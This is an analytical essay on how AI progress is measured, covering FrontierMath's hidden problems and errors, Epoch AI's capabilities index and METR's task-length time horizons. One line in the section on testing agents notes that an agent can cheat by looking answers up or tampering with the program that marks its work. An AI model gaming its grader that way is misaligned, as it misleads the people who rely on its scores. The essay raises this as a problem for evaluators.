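A model can find a shortcut even when nobody has leaked the question. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Epoch AI allows models to look up research, as mathematicians do, so this was not cheating, but it does mean the problem was easier than its author thought.

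Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from hiring mathematicians to write similar problems for training, or from training on published research that uses the same techniques. A model may then score well because it has improved at mathematics in general, or only at hard problems with short numerical answers.

The best evidence of a general improvement comes from outside the benchmark. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI systems solved within a few months, either alone or with people. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist, so the rise in FrontierMath scores probably reflects real progress.

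### Who can find the mistakes?

Secrecy makes errors harder to find, and FrontierMath had many. At launch, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, based on a second review of a random sample. By 11 May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June.

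| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors, more than eight times the original estimate. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If the computer rejected the right answer to all 19, even a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. Some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty therefore came from errors in its problems.

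henry reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. So the access that critics had objected to also helped to expose the faults. Anthropic and Google had no such access, although their models took the same test and could lose marks on the same faulty problems.

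Ordinary readers had even less information. Epoch AI lets the public read models' full attempts at questions in several of its benchmarks, but for FrontierMath it shows only the attempts at ten published problems. One of those ten was worded incorrectly, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. An outsider could have noticed this, but if the problem had been unpublished, the public could not have told those answers from wrong ones.

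When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, the official answer is worth rechecking. But the models may all be making the same mistake. One Tier 4 author thought that models failed his problem because they relied on a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had avoided the error only because his own research required a proof. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to decide which answer is right, and the owner of a hidden test chooses who can see the problems and answers.

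### Does secrecy delay saturation?

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026. It lasted only fourteen months, even though its problems were private and written by experts. One case cannot show whether it would have been saturated sooner with public problems.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding questions is not enough to prevent it. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study is weak evidence against secrecy. Even if private benchmarks became saturated half as often as public ones, about 25% of the time instead of 50%, a sample of four would include two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time, and private benchmarks would then look no better than public ones.

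The researchers found less saturation in tests with more questions, partly because of how they measured it. Their saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error. More questions make the standard error smaller, which raises R and lowers S for the same gap.

Take a test with 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 89%. The standard error of the gap is

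√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / n]

where n is the number of questions that count. Under the paper's square-root rule, n is 20. The standard error is then 9.3 percentage points, R is 0.32 and S is 0.90, which they label "very high" saturation. If all 400 questions count, the standard error is 2.1 points, R is 1.45 and S is 0.12, which they label "low".

They also tested how much their choices matter. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmarks stayed in the same order. There are five bands, from "very low" to "very high".

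| Change to the method | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Use the top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Count every question in full | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so readers can use the index to tell which of two tests is more saturated. Their bands are unstable, although most changes are to a neighbouring band.

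Benchmarks more than five years old were also saturated more often (54.5%) than those from the past two years (42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks were saturated somewhat less often than others of similar age.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He argued that even a test that models solve completely on the day it comes out is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. FrontierMath met this standard by showing that models went from solving almost no research-level problems to solving almost all of them in little more than a year.

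Tests that can separate the leading models are still needed. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski said on the same podcast that we would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated. He expects new tests to keep getting more expensive, but thinks people will pay for them because knowing what AI can do will matter more.

### Secret questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose, as a compromise, to keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the account of what ability the test should measure, with the evidence that it does.

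One argument for secrecy draws on economic models of incentives. In one model, an employer wants good work on two tasks and announces that it will choose at random how much each will count towards the worker's reward, so the worker has to put effort into both. Similarly, a developer that knows the general subject of a test but not its questions has more reason to improve across the whole subject. The model's result depends on assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which task suits them.

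The reason to publish a secret test's design is to build trust. If the test's owner also sells services to the companies it tests, outsiders may suspect the owner of favouring its customers. They cannot check the questions, but a published design at least lets them check what the test is for and who pays for it.

One example they draw on is the SAT. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST does something similar with face recognition. It tests every company's software on the same hidden images and publishes the results.

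FrontierMath already meets part of this standard. Epoch AI publishes its instructions to the models, its testing code and some sample problems. It now discloses OpenAI's role, which it should have done from the start. But FrontierMath has no studies like the College Board's to show what a score predicts about a model's usefulness to mathematicians.

A public design would not have revealed FrontierMath's errors, because the faulty problems and answers were in the secret part. To catch such errors in the SAT, outside specialists continually review the questions and check how each one performs. FrontierMath had reviewers from the beginning, but its full audit came 19 months after launch. A private benchmark needs independent reviewers who can see the questions and have no stake in the scores. This need is greater when a developer keeps its tests to itself, as a later section describes.

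Test questions are also harder to keep secret when testing AI than when testing students. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a model that runs on a company's computers means sending that company the questions. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out problems went through OpenAI's systems, though the official solutions did not have to. For data security, it ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a different company's servers.

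Another approach is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The problems are public, but at launch no answer key existed that could leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two.

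Checking the whole proof also rules out the numerical shortcuts that annoyed Pantone. But someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a model can produce a valid proof of a different and perhaps much easier statement. When the problems are public, any mathematician who knows Lean can look for such mistakes.

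## Many benchmarks in one number: the Epoch Capabilities Index

SWE-bench Verified has broken tasks and FrontierMath had wrong answers, but these faults are unrelated. If many benchmarks have unrelated faults, their combined results should be more informative than any single score. This is probably the best argument for public benchmarks, and Epoch AI applies it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from dozens of tests into one number for each model.

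*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) develops the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Three of the five researchers were at Epoch AI and two were at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

### The formula

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The Greek letter σ stands for the logistic function,

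σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0%, and much stronger ones close to 100%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

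The equation fits equally well if every C and D goes up by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

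| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| o1 (high reasoning setting) | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

For GPT-5 on the harder test, the calculation gives σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.6) = 65%. WinoGrande hardly separates o1 from GPT-5. The harder test separates them well but would be useless for comparing GPT-4 with weaker models.

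### How old tests connect to new ones

A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the benchmark scores. It starts with the same guess for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

This works because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 88% on WinoGrande, which implies a capability of about 2, and 12% on the harder test. Since σ(−2) is 12%, 4 × (2 − D) must equal −2, so the harder test's difficulty is 2.5. A later model that scores 65% on that test then has a capability of 2.65. We can compare it with an old model that was tested only on WinoGrande, even if the two models have no benchmark in common.

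The example treats the slope as known, but in practice the program has to estimate it too, from several models with results on both tests. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores. They also think the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

The combined number predicted METR's time horizon better than the typical single benchmark did. The time horizon, covered in its own section below, is based on how long people take to do the tasks given to AI. The combined number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high figure is easy to get with so few. Epoch AI could not repeat this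 test on today's index, because the index now includes METR's results.

Averaging does not remove faults that benchmarks share. Suppose that 20 tests each have some error, and that any two errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because developers train for all of these tests in similar ways. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent tests:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3

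Nobody has measured the real correlation between the errors, so the number of benchmarks in the index is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. The 59 include SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, EBR-bench and the first two ARC-AGI tests.

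Epoch AI adjusts the scores before combining them. On multiple-choice tests, it counts the score from random guessing as zero. If it knows a benchmark's error rate, it counts the highest achievable score as 100%. It estimates that the original FrontierMath Tier 4 has an error rate of 40%, which makes 60% the highest achievable score, so a score of 30% counts as 50%. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance from different reasoning settings, Epoch AI uses only the best one.

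The published scale is a stretched version of the one in the paper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's figures, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 index points:

(150 − 130) / (2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 24

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year.

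Fable 5.2's score of 174 is well above that trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a gain of 14 points a year from there would give about 168 in November 2026 and 174 five or six months later. This estimate is rough because GPT-5 may not have been exactly on the trend line.

A five-point lead is also not fully secure, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, and a model's score can change when new results arrive for other models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's score as 166, three points lower than the November figure.

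The Bayesian model introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) makes this uncertainty easier to see. It produces a range of plausible values for each score, which Epoch AI can use to estimate the chance that one AI model is really ahead of another. GPT-6 Astra has an estimated 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, a difference in certainty that most readers would miss in a ranking alone.

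One number also hides differences between fields. Lee split Astra's score by field and found that its maths results matched those expected of a model with an overall score of 170, a record at the time. Its software engineering results matched those of a 164 model, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The overall ranking would therefore have misled a company choosing a model to write code.

### Can the index detect a change of pace?

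The index covers a much longer period than any single benchmark, so it should be better at showing whether AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues tested whether it could detect an acceleration by using simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, and if the acceleration affected every model, the method detected it within two or three months.

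They then invented data in which progress was steady. The method reported an acceleration anyway in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose we think an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one. After an alarm, the probability rises to

1 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 72%

which is a reason to look further but a long way from proof.

In the best fit to the real data, progress sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 index points a year to 16. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. Growth in METR's time horizon seems to have sped up by a similar factor in the same year, which makes a false alarm less likely, although both measures depend on many of the same models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* concludes that progress accelerated.

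Epoch AI links the faster pace to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The estimated turning point, April 2024, is several months earlier, but the method can easily be off by a few months. Discussing Fable 5.2, Epoch AI said that AI's contributions to AI research might accelerate progress, and added that the model's score was "just one data point".

### What is a point worth?

Most benchmark scores have no natural units, and neither does an index that combines them. Epoch AI says that its index values are meaningless by themselves but that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The objection is that this equivalence depends on how the scale is defined.

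To see why, replace each capability C with a new number, P = eᶜ. The formula becomes

score = σ(α(ln P − D))

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. It also ranks the models in the same order. But progress looks very different:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 2.65 |
| Gain in C | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
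| Gain in P | | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Progress is steady on the first scale and gets faster every year on the second. Both scales fit the benchmark results equally well, so we cannot use them to tell which scale is right.

Some conclusions are safe from this objection. Choosing different anchor models, so that GPT-5 scored 500 instead of 150, would multiply every slope by the same amount, so a doubling of the pace would still be a doubling. Only changes that stretch one part of the scale more than another cause a problem.

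There is also a reason to prefer C to P. Rearranging the original formula gives the odds of success on a benchmark, meaning the share of the marks a model gets divided by the share it misses:

odds = e^(α(C − D))

A given gain in C multiplies these odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. On WinoGrande, one unit multiplies them by about 2.7. So the scale has a consistent meaning as long as real scores follow the formula. They follow it fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

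But that meaning concerns test results, and people usually want to know something else, such as how much work AI can do. Epoch AI accepts that other quantities may not rise in step with the index. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds, steady progress on the index means that task length grows faster and faster, like P in the table. Faster progress on the index would also make task length accelerate. Anyone who claims that "AI progress is accelerating" therefore needs to say what they are measuring.

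*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that a smaller technical choice, how to treat perfect scores, also affects the results. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally would imply infinite capability. On the invented test with a slope of 4, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 0.58 units, more than a year of progress at the average pace. A model's other results would reduce this effect, but the leading models, whose positions people care about, have the most perfect scores.

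Ho and colleagues note that the weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without changing the questions or answers. The index therefore depends partly on which fields have attracted the most benchmark makers. Ho and colleagues thought their own collection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

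### What do the benchmarks have in common?

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in unrelated fields. Epoch AI thinks companies may be improving models in each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, or models may have a general ability somewhat like IQ. It also suggests that much of the rise in scores could come from models reasoning coherently over longer text.

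The difference matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. If there is a general ability, a model with a high score should also be good at work that nobody trained it for. But if companies are improving one field at a time, a high score is weak evidence of ability in a field they have neglected.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for the common factor in a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The scores covered many small tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Kearns first used a latent factor model, a statistical method that psychologists use to infer abilities from test results. It produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be mostly a stand-in for the size of each language model, meaning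 its number of adjustable values.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to call the factor intelligence, since a developer knows a model's size without testing it. Kearns therefore included size in his "structured capabilities" model, where size influences an AI model's capabilities, which influence its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the data better, given its complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than methods that estimate performance from size and ignore measurement error.

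The index probably measures more than model size. Ho and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computing power and estimated that better methods and data still raised capability by about 0.3 units (7 index points) a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but the whole plausible range, 0.1 to 0.5, is above zero. Kearns's result is therefore mainly a reason for caution when comparing models from the same period, which can differ enormously in size.

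There is also clear evidence that models differ in more than one ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the differences. The first was close to the index, and he named the second "Claudiness", for strong coding combined with weak vision and maths.

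Statistics alone cannot say what to call such a factor. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, makes a philosophical argument about how to give these names a meaning. He considers three theories of what makes a test valid:

- On the causal theory, the ability must really exist inside the test taker and cause the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviour such as addition.
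- On the inferential theory, what matters is whether the evidence supports the way people use the score. He objects that this says too little about what an ability like reasoning is.
- On the theory he prefers, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable results. They called this web of relations a nomological network.

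Researchers would write down the network before building a benchmark. For reasoning, they might expect scores to rise with working memory and to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. They would build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine these into a reasoning score. They would then check whether the scores of many models show this pattern. If they don't, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since AI researchers are still learning how to make them.

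The index meets half of this standard. Its benchmarks agree with each other, but Epoch AI chooses them for being varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and has no theory of which scores should be unrelated. A measure that correlates with everything could be measuring general ability, size or effort. Freiesleben acknowledges a weakness in his own approach, which is that his example network comes from research on human minds, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in language models. He also reports no experiment showing that his method produces better benchmarks.

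### Rankings without meaningful scores

Someone who only wants to know which model is better may not need to determine what the factor is. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models. Scores often fail to carry over even between similar tests.

His evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers tested new designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Popular models ranked in largely the same order there as on the much bigger ImageNet. As a tougher check, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a line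 also quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers published test questions that should have been kept secret according to statistical theory, but the rankings still held up.

Like Sühr and colleagues, Hardt does not think this reliability extends automatically to language models, since a worse model may score higher because it was trained more for the test. He also warns that adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the best models, because the combined ranking depends on which other models are included. The index estimates capabilities instead of merging rankings, but it can also shift when new models are added.

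Zhang (2026), who works with Hardt, measured the disagreement across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Leaving ties aside, a pair of benchmarks with that value puts two models in the same order about 76% of the time:

(1 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.76

So roughly one comparison in four comes out differently on another benchmark.

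To correct for differences in preparation, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave each model the same extra training on each task before testing it. Rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better, and nearly perfectly among models of the same family. A single dimension also described most of the differences in scores. The researchers suspect that the other dimensions in ordinary test results mostly reflect how much each developer had trained its model for particular kinds of task.

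This result is some of the best evidence for a real common factor. If scores rose together only because companies prepared their models for every field, giving all the models the same preparation should have weakened the pattern, but it strengthened it. Model size may partly explain the result, as in Kearns's data, since larger models may also learn more from the same extra training.

The method is hard to apply to the models at the top of the index because it requires retraining each one, and outsiders usually cannot retrain a model that its developer keeps on its own computers. It also measures what a model could do after practice, which is slightly different from what it can do now. A customer who will use the model without further training may reasonably prefer one that has already practiced for the test.

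## Measuring agents by task length: METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress in hours of human work, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little outside the index. METR finds out how long tasks take skilled people, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It calls this the agent's 50% time horizon.

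A team led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). David Rein, another of the researchers, said in a September 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wanted to understand how models could answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet fail at errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR's main worry is that AI could take over much of AI research and speed it up dangerously, and that research consists of long projects rather than exam questions.

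### Why agents are harder to test

A model that answers an exam question gives one reply. An agent that fixes a bug may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Suppose that each step carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of getting through 100 steps is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the risk of failure at each step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 61%, and the number of steps the agent can finish half the time doubles from 69 to 138. A modest gain in reliability can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks. Real agents are more complicated because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

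The scaffold also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares METR's own testing software with its replacement, Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the switch, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Chance could explain changes of this size, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o really did better with the old software. On a larger set of tasks, each of the three models METR tried had almost the same horizon with Inspect as with the old software.

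Testers must also decide how many tokens an agent may use. Rein said METR had been using a limit of about 8 million per task, which his interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared to six Bibles of text. Using that many tokens on a long task was still at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. A higher limit might raise the score, though Epoch AI notes that the gains from longer thinking tend to be logarithmic at best, so each doubling of the limit usually adds no more than the last.

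The number of attempts matters too. An agent with a one-in-four chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in six tries 82% of the time:

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82

METR runs an agent six times on each task and estimates how often it succeeds, so one lucky run doesn't count as mastery. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. For example, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

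Finally, an agent can use its tools to cheat. It might look up the answer online or tamper with the program that marks its work.

### From human hours to a horizon

Of METR's original 170 tasks, 66 were short ones written for the study. The rest came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a few seconds, is to pick which of several files is likely to contain a password. A medium-length task is to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data. In one of the longest, someone has scrambled the numbers that a neural network uses to represent words, and the agent has to restore them. This takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

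METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average.
2. It adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent on the separate test tasks.
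3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the same S-shaped logistic function that Epoch AI uses for its index:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings between t and h, and the slope β is how sharply success falls with each doubling.

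Take an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 23%

To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set p to 0.8. The exponential must then equal 0.25, which puts the task 2.31 doublings below the horizon:

60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12 minutes

The same agent therefore has a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability and a 12-minute horizon at 80%. The ratio is similar for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its published horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56.

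At 99% reliability, the horizon in the worked example would be 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The success rate would follow a different curve if the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. It would halve with each extra hour, so the agent would finish only about 6% of four-hour tasks. Toby Ord found that this model also predicts the results well. METR's logistic curve fits better, and Rein thinks this may be because the test mixes tasks with different failure rates.

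The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by joining small jobs together, because METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### A doubling every few months

METR's first results showed that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results, in minutes.

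| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Error range on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its later figures may differ somewhat from these.

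The new tasks also made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR chose the extra tasks from ones it already had that later passed its quality checks. It had no strict rule about what the collection should represent, and it thinks the extra tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

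The growth rate is still more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the time between doublings stays the same.

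This protection fails if the errors are larger for some task lengths than for others. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

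In the table, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are about four doublings apart, and roughly three of those are in the easy stretch. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore reflect the scale rather than faster progress. This also weakens METR's data as support for Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated that year.

### Running out of long tasks

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and leading models could already do many of them. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated.

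*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

A short calculation shows why the range is so wide. With 31 long tasks, chance alone can easily shift the measured success rate by nine percentage points or so. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a rise from 45% to 55% corresponds to 0.67 doublings, which makes the horizon 59% longer:

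2^0.67 ≈ 1.59

Errors in the estimated human times, and in the slope itself, widen the range further.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August, Epoch AI was describing the measure as it had been "before it saturated".

Adding longer tasks is expensive. Rein guessed that the human timings for HCAST had cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and creating the tasks was harder and cost more. Longer tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. If METR paid $100 an hour and timed three people on each of 50 tasks that take a full working week, the bill would be $600,000:

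3 × 50 × 40 × $100 = $600,000

### The November 2026 update

METR extended the test with a set of much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

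The two figures are roughly consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours in late November 2025. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would reach about 32 hours by early September 2026, when GPT-6 came out. People at METR had expected less. Rein had projected a year earlier that horizons would reach 16 hours by autumn 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

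METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of GPT-4's exam results, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

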